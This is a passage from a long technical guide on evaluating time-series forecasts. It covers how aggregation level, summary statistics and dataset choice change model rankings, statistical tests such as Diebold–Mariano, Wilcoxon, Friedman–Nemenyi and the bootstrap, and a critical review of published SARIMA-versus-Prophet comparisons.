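The two columns differ in more than the unit they score, so Islam and Mohammed removed the other differences one at a time. When both columns used the same 19 methods and eight cuts, the production method ranked second on the total and 17th on single customers. Scoring the total by RMSSE instead of WAPE moved it to first. Weighting each customer by average monthly volume moved it only from 23rd to 20th of 25, so the reversal does not come from counting small customers as much as large ones. They also redrew the set of customers at random 2,000 times, and the method ranked 23rd in 1,992 of the draws.

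This happens because customers' ups and downs largely cancel in the total. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Almost any seasonal method can forecast a smooth total, but using last year's figure as the forecast for a single customer also carries over that year's random variation.

The ranking changes gradually between the two extremes. Islam and Mohammed sorted the customers by size into groups, added up the spending in each group and ranked the 19 methods by their average place. The production method ranked 5th with one group (the market total), 12th with five, 14th with 25, 16th with 125 and 17th with 625. Most of the fall comes with the first split, although each of the five groups still contains more than a thousand customers. On the market total, the production method ranked 2nd by WAPE. With a single series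 and so few cuts, places near the top can easily change.

Because one private data set is thin evidence, they repeated the test on the public M5 sales data from Walmart with seven simple methods. As before, one method adjusts last year's value for momentum. It ranked first on the market total and on the totals of the ten stores, fourth on departments and categories within stores, and last on 30,449 individual items in individual stores. After they added five pretrained networks, the method came second of twelve on the total and last on the items. It also fell from first to last on Australian tourism data, but this evidence was weaker because only one of its six rivals was significantly better on the individual series. Those series are already smooth, so adding them up cancels little noise.

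The retailer should score the forecasts at the level where somebody acts on them. That means scoring each product if a buyer orders products separately, or the total if the forecasts are only used for a yearly budget.

### Several winners from one set of scores

The scores for single customers also show what the choice of summary does to a real leaderboard. Across the 11,516 combinations of customer and cut, four summaries put four different methods first:

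| Summary | Best method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean RMSSE | DeepAR, a neural network trained on all customers | 0.806 |
| Median RMSSE | TimesFM 2.5, a pretrained network | 0.519 |
| Average place among the 25 methods | IMAPA, a method for irregular demand | 10.33 |
| Share of cases in which it beats the production method | FlowState, a pretrained network | 76% |

The margins are small. DeepAR's average rank is 10.44, and Islam and Mohammed treat differences below 0.37 as indistinguishable. DeepAR's first place is also based on only 90% of the cases, because it needed more history than some customers had. The same was true of three other methods, including Prophet, which came last. The production method ranks near the bottom whichever summary is used, so here the choice of summary changes the order of the leading methods but leaves the weak ones near the bottom.

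LightGBM's average rank was 13.39, against 16.84 for the production method, and it had the lower RMSSE in 7,443 of the 11,516 cases (65%). But when Islam and Mohammed pooled the absolute errors from all months into one comparison, LightGBM was significantly worse. A method can win most cases and still have a higher pooled error if its losses are larger than its wins, as SARIMA's are on product E. If the pooled errors are in dollars, as the description suggests, a few large customers may account for most of the result.

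The best model also differed by type of customer. Islam and Mohammed grouped customers by how often they bought and how much the amounts varied. NHITS was best for regular buyers, IMAPA for those who bought rarely but in steady amounts, and DeepAR for the other two groups.

### Looking behind the average with ModelRadar

Cerqueira et al. designed *ModelRadar*, a framework with a Python package, to show what an average SMAPE hides. They tested 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series from four public collections, cutting each series once and holding out one year.

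Besides the mean, they calculated the *expected shortfall*, a measure from finance. For each method, they sorted the series by SMAPE and averaged the worst 10%:

ES = (1/k) · (sum of the k highest SMAPE scores), where k is 10% of the number of series, rounded down

With five products k would be zero, so the measure needs at least ten products, and many more to be stable. If we take the worst 20% of the five-product table, the expected shortfall is 70% for SARIMA and 45% for Prophet. It is computed on each method's own worst series, so it compares how badly the methods fail and not how they do on the same difficult products.

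They also reported the win rate, both with and without counting two methods as equal when their SMAPEs were within 10% of each other. This margin is relative, so SMAPEs of 10.0% and 10.8% would count as equal.

NHITS had the best mean SMAPE, and automatic exponential smoothing came second. Exponential smoothing also did about as well as NHITS in the count of wins, ties and losses, but its expected shortfall was poor. It matched NHITS on most series but had larger errors on a few. LightGBM had a poor mean SMAPE but the second-best expected shortfall.

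*Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2024) compared seven methods on 99,140 series. NHITS had the best average SMAPE but beat Theta on only about 50% of the series, so the average was little help in choosing between the two for a single series.

*ModelRadar* then splits the average by condition:

| Condition | Most accurate by mean SMAPE | Known before forecasting? |
|---|---|---|
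| First step of the horizon | Exponential smoothing and Theta | yes |
| Last step of the horizon | NHITS | yes |
| Stationary series | Theta | yes, roughly |
| Non-stationary series | NHITS | yes, roughly |
| Unusual observations | Exponential smoothing, Theta and a transformer network all beat NHITS | no |
| The hardest 10% of series | Simple exponential smoothing | no |

An observation counts as unusual if it falls outside the seasonal naive forecast's 99% prediction interval, and a series counts as hard if that forecast did badly on its holdout. Neither can be known in advance, so a retailer can't use these rows to choose a model for next month, but they do indicate which model is safer when surprises are harmful. Because difficulty is defined by where the seasonal naive forecast fails, methods that forecast differently from it also have an advantage. NHITS was still ahead on the hard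 series in the earlier study, which used a 5% threshold and also included yearly series, but by a smaller margin.

The average over all 75,797 series mostly reflects the M4 competition, which supplied 72,000 of them (95%). A method could do badly on all the tourism series without visibly changing its mean error. Averaging within each collection first would have given the smaller collections more influence.

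In the preprint, PatchTST, another neural network, was not among the top three on any criterion, but in the version published in the journal *Machine Learning*, Cerqueira et al. report it as the best method overall. The pattern was more stable, since PatchTST too beat the classical methods only when forecasting several steps ahead, and exponential smoothing and Theta again performed better on unusual observations.

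### Using a different model for each product

If SARIMA is better on products A to D and Prophet on E, the retailer could use each model where it is better. Chosen with hindsight, this combination has a mean SMAPE of 19.6%, lower than either model alone. In a fair test, the tester has to choose before seeing the scores. If the tester picks a model for each product using only the first two cuts, the choices are the same, and at the third cut the combination scores 19.0%, against 20.6% for Prophet and 31.0% for SARIMA.

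The invented example favors this idea because the same model nearly always wins for a given product. Islam and Mohammed tested it on real customers by replaying the rule that the marketplace uses. For each customer, the rule scores every method at earlier cuts, discards those with a large bias and averages the forecasts of the three best. Always using the production method gave a mean RMSSE of 0.946, while picking the best single method for each case with hindsight gave 0.540. The rule gave 0.724, which closes 55% of the gap between them.

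Using DeepAR for every customer, with the production method as a fallback for those with too little history, closed 52% of the gap. Most of the gain came from dropping a weak method, and choosing separately for each customer added little. For customers whose purchases were both rare and uneven in size, the single model was slightly better than the rule.

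## Judging whether a difference is larger than the noise

One model can beat another on every product even when the gap between their mean SMAPEs is smaller than the standard deviations that backtest reports often give alongside the means. For products A to D in the five-product table, SARIMA averages 13.25% and Prophet 15.25%, each with a standard deviation of 4.35 points across the four products, but SARIMA wins by exactly two points on every product. Readers who conclude that the two models are equally good because the gap is smaller than the spread are therefore wrong in this case.

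### Spread across products and the paired difference

The 4.35 points reflect how much the products differ in difficulty. Product D is harder to forecast than product A whichever model the retailer uses. A fifth, much harder product would widen both spreads even if SARIMA also won on it by two points.

To compare the models, the tester should subtract one score from the other on each product and look at the spread of the differences. Difficulty that affects both models equally then cancels out. With n products, the standard error of the average difference is

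SE = (standard deviation of the differences) / √n

The differences for products A to D are all the same, so the standard error in a paired test is zero. An unpaired test, which ignores that both models forecast the same products, would give a standard error of 3.1 points. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, explains that both tests compare the same gap, but the paired test removes the variation between data sets from the standard error.

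A paired comparison can still be inconclusive. With product E included, the differences (SARIMA minus Prophet) are −2, −2, −2, −2 and +25. They average 3.4 points in Prophet's favour, with a standard deviation of 12.1 and a standard error of 5.4. A paired t-test divides the average by its standard error, which gives a t-statistic of 0.63. The corresponding p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally accurate, is 0.56, so this gap could easily be chance.

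Demšar warns against the t-test for this kind of comparison because it assumes that a point of difference means the same on every data set. With fewer than about 30 data sets, it also requires normally distributed differences, and a single outlier can inflate the standard error, as product E does here.

The *sign test* only counts wins. If the two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win on any product. Of the 32 possible outcomes across five products, 12 have one model winning at least four, so SARIMA's four wins out of five give a two-sided p-value of 12/32 = 0.375. Even five wins out of five would give 0.0625, slightly too high for significance at the 5% level, although Demšar's table lists that result as significant. The sign test therefore needs at least six products to reach significance at that level.

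### Spread across cuts

Scores also vary from one cut to the next. In the five-product table, the averages for the three cuts have a standard deviation of 5.7 points for SARIMA and 0.5 for Prophet. These figures measure stability over time, not how hard the products are to forecast. Stability can matter to users such as a retailer whose system places orders automatically, who may prefer a steady error to a lower average with occasional bad quarters.

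Three cuts give a very poor estimate of this spread. If the cuts were independent and the scores normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For SARIMA, that interval is 3 to 36 points. Twelve independent cuts would narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1.7 times the measured value, but twelve monthly cuts with a six-month horizon have overlapping test windows, so their estimate would be less precise than that.

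The 15 pairs of scores in the table are not 15 independent observations. SARIMA's three wins on product A, for example, largely repeat one result, because the product is the same and the training sets overlap. Counting all 15 pairs separately gives SARIMA 12 wins, two losses and a tie. If we ignore the tie, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.013, compared with 0.375 when the five products are the observations. Demšar points out that the tests designed for repeated measurements require those measurements to be independent, and knew of none that could handle overlapping training data.

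### One series: the Diebold–Mariano test

For a single product, the usual choice is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It is a paired test that allows for overlapping forecasts. The tester runs it separately for each lead time h:

1. For each of the N cuts, subtract one model's score from the other's. Any error measure will do, including the SMAPE score of a single month, but it should be the one that produced the ranking.
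2. Average the differences to get d̄.
3. Calculate V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ₍ₕ₋₁₎). Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the autocovariance at lag k, which is positive if differences k cuts apart tend to be on the same side of the average.
4. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = d̄ / √(V/N).
5. Multiply by the small-sample correction of Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), √[(N + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/N) / N], and compare the result with a t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom.

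Step 3 deals with the overlap. Two-month-ahead forecasts made in June for August and in July for September are both made before August's value is known, so a surprise in August can affect both errors. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) repeats Diebold and Mariano's observation that, for ideal forecasts h steps ahead, errors depend on each other only if they are at most h − 1 steps apart.

Suppose a tester has 12 monthly cuts and subtracts SARIMA's score from Prophet's, so a positive difference means SARIMA had the lower error. The differences might change gradually: 0, 2, 3, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1, −1, −3, −2. The same numbers might also come in an irregular order: 3, −1, 4, 2, −2, 5, 1, 3, −3, 6, 0, 6. In both cases the average is 2 points and the variance γ₀ is 8.5.

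| Lead time and order | V | Corrected statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month ahead, either order | 8.5 | 2.28 | 0.04 |
| Two months ahead, gradual | 21.3 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| Two months ahead, jumpy | −2.5 | undefined | none |
| Two months ahead, jumpy, with Newey–West weights | 3.0 | 3.50 | 0.005 |

For forecasts one month ahead, the corrected test is identical to a paired t-test. For forecasts two months ahead, the gradual differences are no longer significant, because neighbouring forecasts are affected by the same unexpected change, which makes several wins in a row weaker evidence that one model is better.

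The jumpy order makes the estimated variance negative, which a true variance can't be. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that this happens often when forecasts are several steps ahead and samples are small. One remedy is the Newey–West estimator, which gives less weight to longer lags and can't be negative. Here it turns an undefined result into a highly significant one, so the p-value depends too much on the variance formula to be reliable.

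The correction in step 5 also grows with the lead time. With 12 cuts, it multiplies the statistic by 0.96 at one month ahead, 0.79 at three months and 0.54 at six. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning methods with a standard economic model of inflation, applies the correction because its samples of 204 to 208 observations are modest for this test, even though they are far larger than the 12 observations available to the retailer with a 60-month series.

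Averaging each model's score over all six months of a holdout doesn't solve the problem. The 12 resulting differences come from holdouts that overlap by up to five months, so the formula requires estimating five autocovariances from them. Using cuts six months apart would avoid the overlap but leave only two of the 12 differences.

The test doesn't require independent or normally distributed errors. Its main condition, according to Victor Richmond Jose's overview of such tests in the survey *Forecasting* (2020), is that the difference is *covariance stationary*, meaning that the average gap and its autocovariances stay the same throughout the test period. Product E breaks this condition because the gap between the models grows from 0 to 15 to 60 points. The rule of stopping at lag h − 1 can also fail. If Prophet misses a permanent drop in sales, it will forecast too high for many months in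 a row, and the differences may stay correlated for much longer than the horizon. The test then understates the noise.

Jose also notes that Diebold and Mariano designed their test to compare two sets of forecasts, although people widely use it to compare models. A significant result for 2024 and 2025 therefore means that SARIMA's forecasts were better in conditions like those of 2024 and 2025.

*Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) compares a repaired version of a tree-based forecasting method with the original, and the repaired version wins at every cut on every data set. The Diebold–Mariano statistics range from 7 to 251, but because the cuts overlap, the paper treats them as a measure of the size of the effect and relies on the sign test to judge significance. The sign test doesn't assume a particular distribution for the differences, but it does assume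 independent observations, so ten wins at ten overlapping cuts are weaker evidence than ten wins at independent cuts.

A test on a single product will often find no significant difference, as happened at most of Monahan and da Silva's European stations. At one month ahead with 12 cuts, the average gap has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations of the monthly differences to be significant at the 5% level, which is 1.9 points of SMAPE in the example. A smaller gap may well be real, but the backtest is too short to show it. The retailer can then reasonably choose the model that is cheaper or easier to run.

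### Two models on many series: Wilcoxon's signed-rank test

With many products, the tester can use one difference per product, averaged over all its cuts. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks these differences by absolute size, from smallest to largest, and adds up the ranks separately for each model's wins. If the models are equally good, the two sums should be similar. Larger wins count for more than smaller ones, unlike in the sign test, but a single extreme product affects the result less than it would in a t-test.

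In the five-product table, the four differences of two points share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and product E gets 5. The ranks of SARIMA's wins add up to 10, and Prophet's single win has rank 5. Of the 32 ways to assign the wins, 24 give rank sums at least this unequal, so the p-value is 0.75. This is higher than the sign test's 0.375 because Prophet's only win is the largest difference.

With more data sets, Wilcoxon's test usually detects more differences than the sign test. Demšar compares a decision-tree method with a tuned version of it on 14 data sets. The Wilcoxon rank sums are 93 and 12, and the difference is significant at the 5% level because the smaller sum is no more than 21. The sign test, with 11 wins out of 14, has an exact p-value of 0.057, which is not significant at that level.

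Demšar recommends Wilcoxon's test for comparing two methods. The test assumes that the data sets are independent and that a larger difference on one data set matters more than a smaller one on another. The second assumption is questionable for SMAPE, because a ten-point difference on a product like E may matter less than a two-point difference on a bestseller. Rounding the scores before the test creates ties, which weaken it.

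### More than two models: Friedman and Nemenyi

Comparing seven methods in pairs takes 21 tests. If all seven were equally good, about one of those tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

The *Friedman test* asks first whether there is any difference at all. It ranks the k methods on each of N series, averages each method's ranks to get R₁ to Rₖ, and calculates

χ² = 12N / (k(k+1)) · [ΣRⱼ² − k(k+1)²/4]

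If the result is significant, the *Nemenyi test* compares the methods in pairs. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the *critical difference*:

CD = q · √( k(k+1) / 6N )

where q depends on the number of methods and is 2.343 for three methods at the 5% level.

Suppose SARIMA, Prophet and a seasonal naive forecast have average ranks of 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3 on 50 products. The Friedman statistic is 9.0, with a p-value of about 0.01, so the three are not all equally good. The critical difference is 0.47, so SARIMA is significantly better than the naive forecast, but Prophet is not significantly different from either. This means 50 products are too few to tell whether Prophet belongs with the good models or the bad ones. Demšar calls it nonsense to place a model in both groups, because it can't belong to both. With only five products, the critical difference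 would be 1.48, while the largest possible difference between the average ranks of three methods is 2.

The test assumes that the rows of the ranking table are independent. If the tester enters every combination of 50 products and 12 cuts as a separate row, N becomes 600 and the critical difference shrinks to 0.14. All three models then look significantly different from each other, although there are still only 50 products. Islam and Mohammed measured this effect in their own ranking, where one customer could supply up to eight rows. With one randomly chosen cut per customer, the critical difference widened from 0.37 to 0.92. Going by their published average ranks, six methods instead of four would then be indistinguishable from the leader, including a simple three-month moving average.

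To compare several methods with one reference method, it is better not to test every pair, because the extra tests make real differences harder to detect. Demšar recommends procedures such as Holm's, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one less, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its limit. In Demšar's example, three tuned versions of a method have p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607 against the untuned one. The limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two versions are significantly better. If all three had to meet the strictest limit, only the first would pass.

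### Resampling whole series

A *bootstrap* estimates how much the result would vary with a different set of products. The tester draws products at random from the list, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the original. Some products appear more than once and others not at all. The tester recalculates the average difference on the new list, repeats both steps a thousand times or more, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

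With five products we can work out the probabilities exactly, since the result depends only on how often product E appears:

| Times E appears | Probability | Average difference (SARIMA minus Prophet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | −2.0 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 8.8 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 14.2 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.7% | 19.6 or 25.0 |

The 95% interval runs from −2.0 to 14.2 points, and SARIMA has the lower mean SMAPE in about a third of the resamples. These results are more useful than "p = 0.56" because they show that the ranking depends on whether the product range includes products like E. Resampling can't show what would happen with kinds of product missing from the original five, so it is reliable only with many more products.

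The tester should draw whole products, with all their cuts, rather than single scores. Drawing from the 15 pairs of scores as if they were independent would lower the standard error from 4.8 to 4.1 points on the same data.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use this method in *fev-bench*, a public benchmark with 100 forecasting tasks and 21 models. They redraw the 100 tasks 1,000 times and calculate 95% intervals for two comparisons between each pair of models: the share of tasks on which one beats the other, and the average reduction in error, based on a geometric mean. They report no intervals for a single model's average score because such intervals ignore the correlation between models, which is also the problem with comparing standard deviations across products. They also chose not to use the Nemenyi test, which they describe as often conservative and limited to a yes-or-no answer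 that doesn't show the size of the difference.

On the main measure used by Shchur and colleagues, which scores ranges as well as single forecasts, the three leading models beat a randomly chosen rival on 91.4% (Chronos-2), 83.3% (TiRex) and 79.6% (TimesFM-2.5) of tasks. The intervals show that Chronos-2 is clearly ahead of every other model. The intervals for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlap heavily, so Shchur and colleagues leave second place open, whereas a leaderboard without intervals would rank TiRex second.

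The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because some tasks are closely related. Hourly, daily, weekly and monthly versions of the same Texas electricity records count as four tasks, and daily, weekly and monthly versions of the Walmart sales data count as three. Giving each subject area or each data frequency equal weight left the ranking nearly unchanged, which suggests that the order of the models doesn't depend on these duplicates.

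### Shocks that hit every series in the same month

Wilcoxon's test, the Friedman test and a bootstrap over products all assume that the products are independent, but products in the same shop rarely are. A heatwave, a strike or a late Easter affects many products in the same month, and all the products share the same training cuts.

*Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) studies economic forecasts for many countries, where a shock like the global financial crisis affects the errors for every country at once. Subtracting one model's error from the other's removes the shock only if it affects both models equally. If SARIMA adapts to a sudden drop in sales and Prophet doesn't, the difference between their errors moves in the same direction for every product. According to *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025), the differences between forecasts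 inherit the dependence in the errors.

A simple formula shows how much evidence this costs. If the differences on any two products have a correlation of ρ, then n products are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 50 products are worth 4.6 independent products, and 1,000 products are worth 4.98. The number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5. Adding products from the same shop over the same months soon stops helping.

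The simplest remedy is to average the differences over all products at each cut and test those averages. In the five-product table, the averages are −1.6, +1.4 and +10.4. Their mean is still 3.4 points, but the sample now has three observations, with a standard error of 3.6. It would still have three if the retailer had 5,000 products. The cuts must also be far enough apart that their holdouts don't overlap, or the test must account for the overlap, as the Diebold–Mariano test does.

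The bootstrap over products estimates how the ranking would vary among similar products in the same months. The averages over products at each cut estimate how it would vary in other months, which is what a retailer choosing a model for next year needs to know.

### How pooling changes the verdict

Islam and Mohammed ran the same Diebold–Mariano test on their marketplace's total spending and on its single customers, always against the method that the marketplace had in production:

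| | Market total | Single customers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors pooled in the test | 126 | 66,068 |
| Rival methods | 18 | 24 |
| Significantly better than the production method | 0 | 19 |
| Significantly worse | 10 | 4 |

The test found a significant difference for 10 of the 18 rival models compared on 126 errors, and for 23 of the 24 compared on 66,068 errors. On the public Walmart data, none of six rival models was significantly better when compared on 120 pooled errors, but all six were when compared on about 1.4 million.

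Part of the change is real, since the production method ranked second on the total and near the bottom on single customers. But the number of errors also matters on its own. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 524 times as many independent errors, a gap about 23 times smaller becomes significant. To be significant, the gap has to be about 0.17 standard deviations of the differences with 126 errors, but only 0.008 with 66,068. A gap that small may be too small for a buyer to notice, even if it is real.

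The errors aren't independent either, because one shock in the market affects thousands of customers at once. Islam and Mohammed therefore averaged the differences over customers within each calendar month and tested the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the production method were still significantly better. This check is more convincing than the tiny p-values from the pooled test, and it takes almost no computation.

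For large collections, Islam and Mohammed recommend reporting the distance between average ranks along with the p-values. Adding more series shrinks the critical difference but doesn't increase the distance between average ranks. For a retailer, the most useful figure is probably the difference in SMAPE with an interval, such as "SARIMA's SMAPE is 0.3 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.4". The retailer can then decide whether 0.3 points is worth the cost of switching.

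### Choosing the data sets

None of these tests can correct for a biased choice of data. If a tester picks the data sets on which a favourite model does well, the paired differences will be consistent and the p-value low.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much freedom this choice gives. They ranked 13 forecasting methods by SMAPE on 13 benchmark data sets, including the M3, M4 and M5 competition data. The methods ranged from seasonal naive and ARIMA to recent neural networks. They then searched for the selection of data sets that made each method look best:

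| Data sets chosen | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

With four data sets, which Roque and colleagues describe as typical for published studies, six of the 13 methods could appear best. Going from three data sets to six reduced the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%, but even with six, 77% of the methods could still rank in the top three.

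Methods whose ranks varied a lot gained the most from the selection of data sets. Informer and TCN, two neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the data set. A study could have presented Informer as best on up to five data sets and TCN on up to six. NHITS and exponential smoothing had the best median ranks, though NHITS fell as low as tenth on some data sets. Exponential smoothing's ranks varied less, apart from one data set where it came twelfth.

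These percentages are a worst case, because they assume that somebody searches for the most flattering selection. But Roque and colleagues also use "cherry-picking" for accidental selection. A researcher who reuses the four data sets from an earlier paper may end up with a selection that suits a particular kind of model. A retailer may do the same by testing only the products with long, complete sales records, which tend to be established products with steady demand. The tester can avoid this by choosing the products before running any model, either all of them or a random sample, and reporting the results for every product chosen.

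## What published comparisons of SARIMA and Prophet show

Published comparisons differ on whether SARIMA or Prophet forecasts better. Prophet has mostly done better on daily or hourly data with more than one seasonal cycle, especially when forecasting months ahead. ARIMA models have done better on short histories and short horizons. Most of these comparisons use a single holdout, and some give one model an unfair advantage, so each result has to be interpreted in light of the study's design.

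### Prophet's debut and two early challenges

Taylor and Letham tested Prophet in the 2018 paper that introduced it, mainly on the daily number of events created on Facebook. They used *simulated historical forecasts*, their name for a rolling-origin backtest with a limited number of cutoff dates. They argued that this takes less computing than forecasting from every date and gives less correlated errors. They compared Prophet with automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing, a seasonal naive forecast and TBATS, a smoothing method that can handle several seasonal cycles. Prophet, on its default settings, had a lower MAPE than all of them at every horizon.

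The choice of data explains much of Prophet's advantage. Event creation on Facebook follows weekly and yearly cycles and dips at the end of the year. Taylor and Letham report that automatic ARIMA missed the seasonal patterns, and that all the other methods overreacted to the dip because they didn't model the yearly cycle well. Prophet therefore did well on the kind of data Facebook built it for, but one series chosen by its developers can't show how it does on other kinds.

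Nixtla's *AutoARIMA Comparison (Prophet and pmdarima)* gives the opposite result. Nixtla sells forecasting software and uses the page to promote its own version of automatic ARIMA. The test uses 16 hourly series from the M4 competition, each with 700 hours of history, with one cut and a 48-hour horizon. ARIMA had an MAE of 680 and Prophet 1,059, so ARIMA's error was 36% lower.

Nixtla tried 80 combinations of Prophet settings for each series and kept the one that did best on the last 48 hours of the training data, but the search left out Prophet's defaults. The smallest trend flexibility it tried was τ = 0.1, twice the default. It also switched on the yearly seasonal curve for every series, although 700 hours is only 29 days. By default, Prophet fits a yearly curve only if it has about two years of data. With one month, the yearly curve acts as a second, very flexible trend, which can drift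 badly beyond the end of the data.

The average MAE also depends mostly on a few large series. ARIMA's MAE was about 20 units on two of the 16 series, against an average of 680 across all of them. A scaled measure such as MASE would have avoided this. The test therefore shows that Nixtla's ARIMA beat an oddly configured Prophet over two days, which is weak evidence of either model's accuracy six months ahead.

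*Orbit* (2020), a paper about Uber's forecasting package of the same name, is a better challenge to Prophet because neither SARIMA nor Prophet was the product on show. It compares average SMAPE on three of Uber's own data sets and on the weekly M4 series. SARIMA had one fixed structure, (1,1,1)(1,0,0), and no search for better orders:

| Data | SARIMA | Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| Uber riders, weekly | 0.110 | 0.121 |
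| Uber drivers, weekly | 0.207 | 0.274 |
| Uber food delivery, daily | 0.221 | 0.309 |
| M4, weekly | 0.076 | 0.192 |

SARIMA won on all four, despite the lack of tuning. On the M4 data, the standard deviation of Prophet's scores is 0.321, much larger than their mean. This suggests that Prophet failed completely on a few series, and medians might show a much smaller gap. The other three gaps don't have this problem, though the one for weekly rider numbers is only about one percentage point.

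### Electricity and retail comparisons that Prophet won

Electricity demand has cycles within the day, the week and the year, which suits Prophet's way of adding up seasonal curves. In Debnath, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting*, the US utility Dominion Energy forecast the daily peak load on its network. Its planners need such forecasts months ahead to decide when they can safely switch off a power line for maintenance. They had seven years of data and held out the last 365 days. Rolling cuts inside the training data picked the candidates, but the published scores come from the holdout year alone:

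| Model | MAPE | SMAPE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | not given | 0.059 | 2,145 |
| SARIMA | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1,960 |
| Prophet | 0.081 | 0.041 | 1,555 |
| Linear regression | 0.080 | 0.042 | 1,484 |
| LightGBM | 0.065 | 0.033 | 1,184 |

Prophet's MAE was 21% below SARIMA's. SARIMA beat the seasonal naive forecast by only 9%. (For errors of this size SMAPE should nearly equal MAPE, and here it is half, so the formula probably lacks the factor of 2. On the 200% scale, Prophet scores 8.2% and SARIMA 10.4%.)

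Linear regression and LightGBM also used the daily peak temperature. Debnath and colleagues don't explain whether these two models used the actual temperatures for the holdout year or forecasts of them. If the models used the actual temperatures, part of their lead comes from information that wouldn't be available when making a real forecast. This doesn't affect the comparison of Prophet with SARIMA, but that comparison covers only one utility and one year, and a mild winter could have made either model look better than it is.

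*Comparing SARIMA and Prophet Models for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) also finds that Prophet is more accurate, with lower MAE, RMSE and MAPE. It uses hourly demand from 2015 to mid-2020, with one split into training, validation and test data. Adding holidays to Prophet brought almost no improvement because the weekly cycle already explained most of the variation. If the test period came at the end of the record, it included the spring of 2020, when lockdowns changed electricity use in many countries, so the results can't establish which model is better in a normal year.

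The largest reported win for Prophet is on retail sales. In *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*, Sidney Shapiro and Burhanuddin Panvelwala forecast daily sales in 2017 from data for 2013 to 2016, and Tesla's daily share price in 2024 from data for 2015 to 2023. Each test has a single cut, and the errors are on the log scale:

| Model | RMSE, retail sales | RMSE, Tesla share price |
|---|---|---|
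| Prophet | 0.121 | 0.098 |
| ARIMA, automatic search without seasonal terms | 0.274 | 0.064 |
| SARIMA with a weekly season | 0.312 | not tested |
| Random forest | 0.269 | 0.075 |

Prophet's model of the retail series included a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and US holidays. SARIMA had only the weekly cycle and had to forecast a whole year from the end of December, so its poor forecasts for July are unsurprising. SARIMA also did worse than the ARIMA model without seasonal terms, which suggests that its fixed orders were a poor choice. Every ARIMA model beat Prophet on the share price, which has no seasonal pattern for Prophet to use.

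Shapiro and Panvelwala report a Diebold–Mariano statistic of −12 for Prophet against SARIMA on the retail data, which is far too large in magnitude. Their printed code uses the setting for one-step-ahead forecasts, although the forecasts reach a year ahead from a single cutoff, so it ignores the correlation between neighbouring errors. The MAPE of 1.33% for Prophet is also misleading because it is a percentage of log sales. In actual sales, Prophet's typical error was closer to 9%.

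A more basic problem is that the numbers don't match the data sets the paper describes, so this win should count for very little. The Tesla series has 2,609 observations, exactly the number of weekdays in those ten years, but a series of closing prices would be shorter because the exchange closes on public holidays. The paper also gives an access date of 15 December 2024 for prices that run to 31 December. In the retail data, the smallest daily total is 316.51 units, though a sum of whole units can't have decimals.

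### Three products and two test periods

Nascimento's (2025) master's thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Classical Models and Foundation Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, comes closer to the retailer's problem. The data are weekly sales of camcorders, media tablets and toys in Portugal from 2022 to 2024. Nascimento made two cuts and held out the eight weeks after each, one in March and April 2024 and the other in November and December. He or she used an automatic search to choose the SARIMA orders, with a season of 52 weeks, and rightly chose Prophet's settings with rolling cuts inside the training data.

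Here are the versions without holiday or promotion variables:

| Product and test period | RMSE, SARIMA | RMSE, Prophet | MAPE, SARIMA | MAPE, Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camcorders, spring | 123 | 104 | 29.8% | 25.7% |
| Tablets, spring | 498 | 562 | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Toys, spring | 60,447 | 178,957 | 17.8% | 67.5% |
| Camcorders, Nov–Dec | 254 | 238 | 21.5% | 19.7% |
| Tablets, Nov–Dec | 4,879 | 3,248 | 26.3% | 22.0% |
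| Toys, Nov–Dec | 133,512 | 131,077 | 12.4% | 17.6% |

Prophet ranks first in four of the six comparisons by RMSE and in three by MAPE. By RMSE, the top-ranked model changes between spring and the end of the year for two of the three products.

The spring result for toys depends on an indicator for the Christmas weeks. When Nascimento added it, Prophet's RMSE fell from 178,957 to 40,535, below SARIMA's. The spring test included no Christmas weeks, so the indicator can only have helped indirectly, by changing how Prophet fitted the earlier Christmas peaks or which settings the search chose. In the year-end test, the indicator raised Prophet's RMSE from 131,077 to 344,692. The training data contain only two Christmases, too few to estimate the effect reliably.

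The tuning also looks unstable. For camcorders, the search chose τ = 0.01 in the spring and τ = 0.5 at the end of the year, the smallest and largest values available. The most complex version of Prophet had 1,536 possible combinations of settings, and two or three years of weekly data are too few to rank that many.

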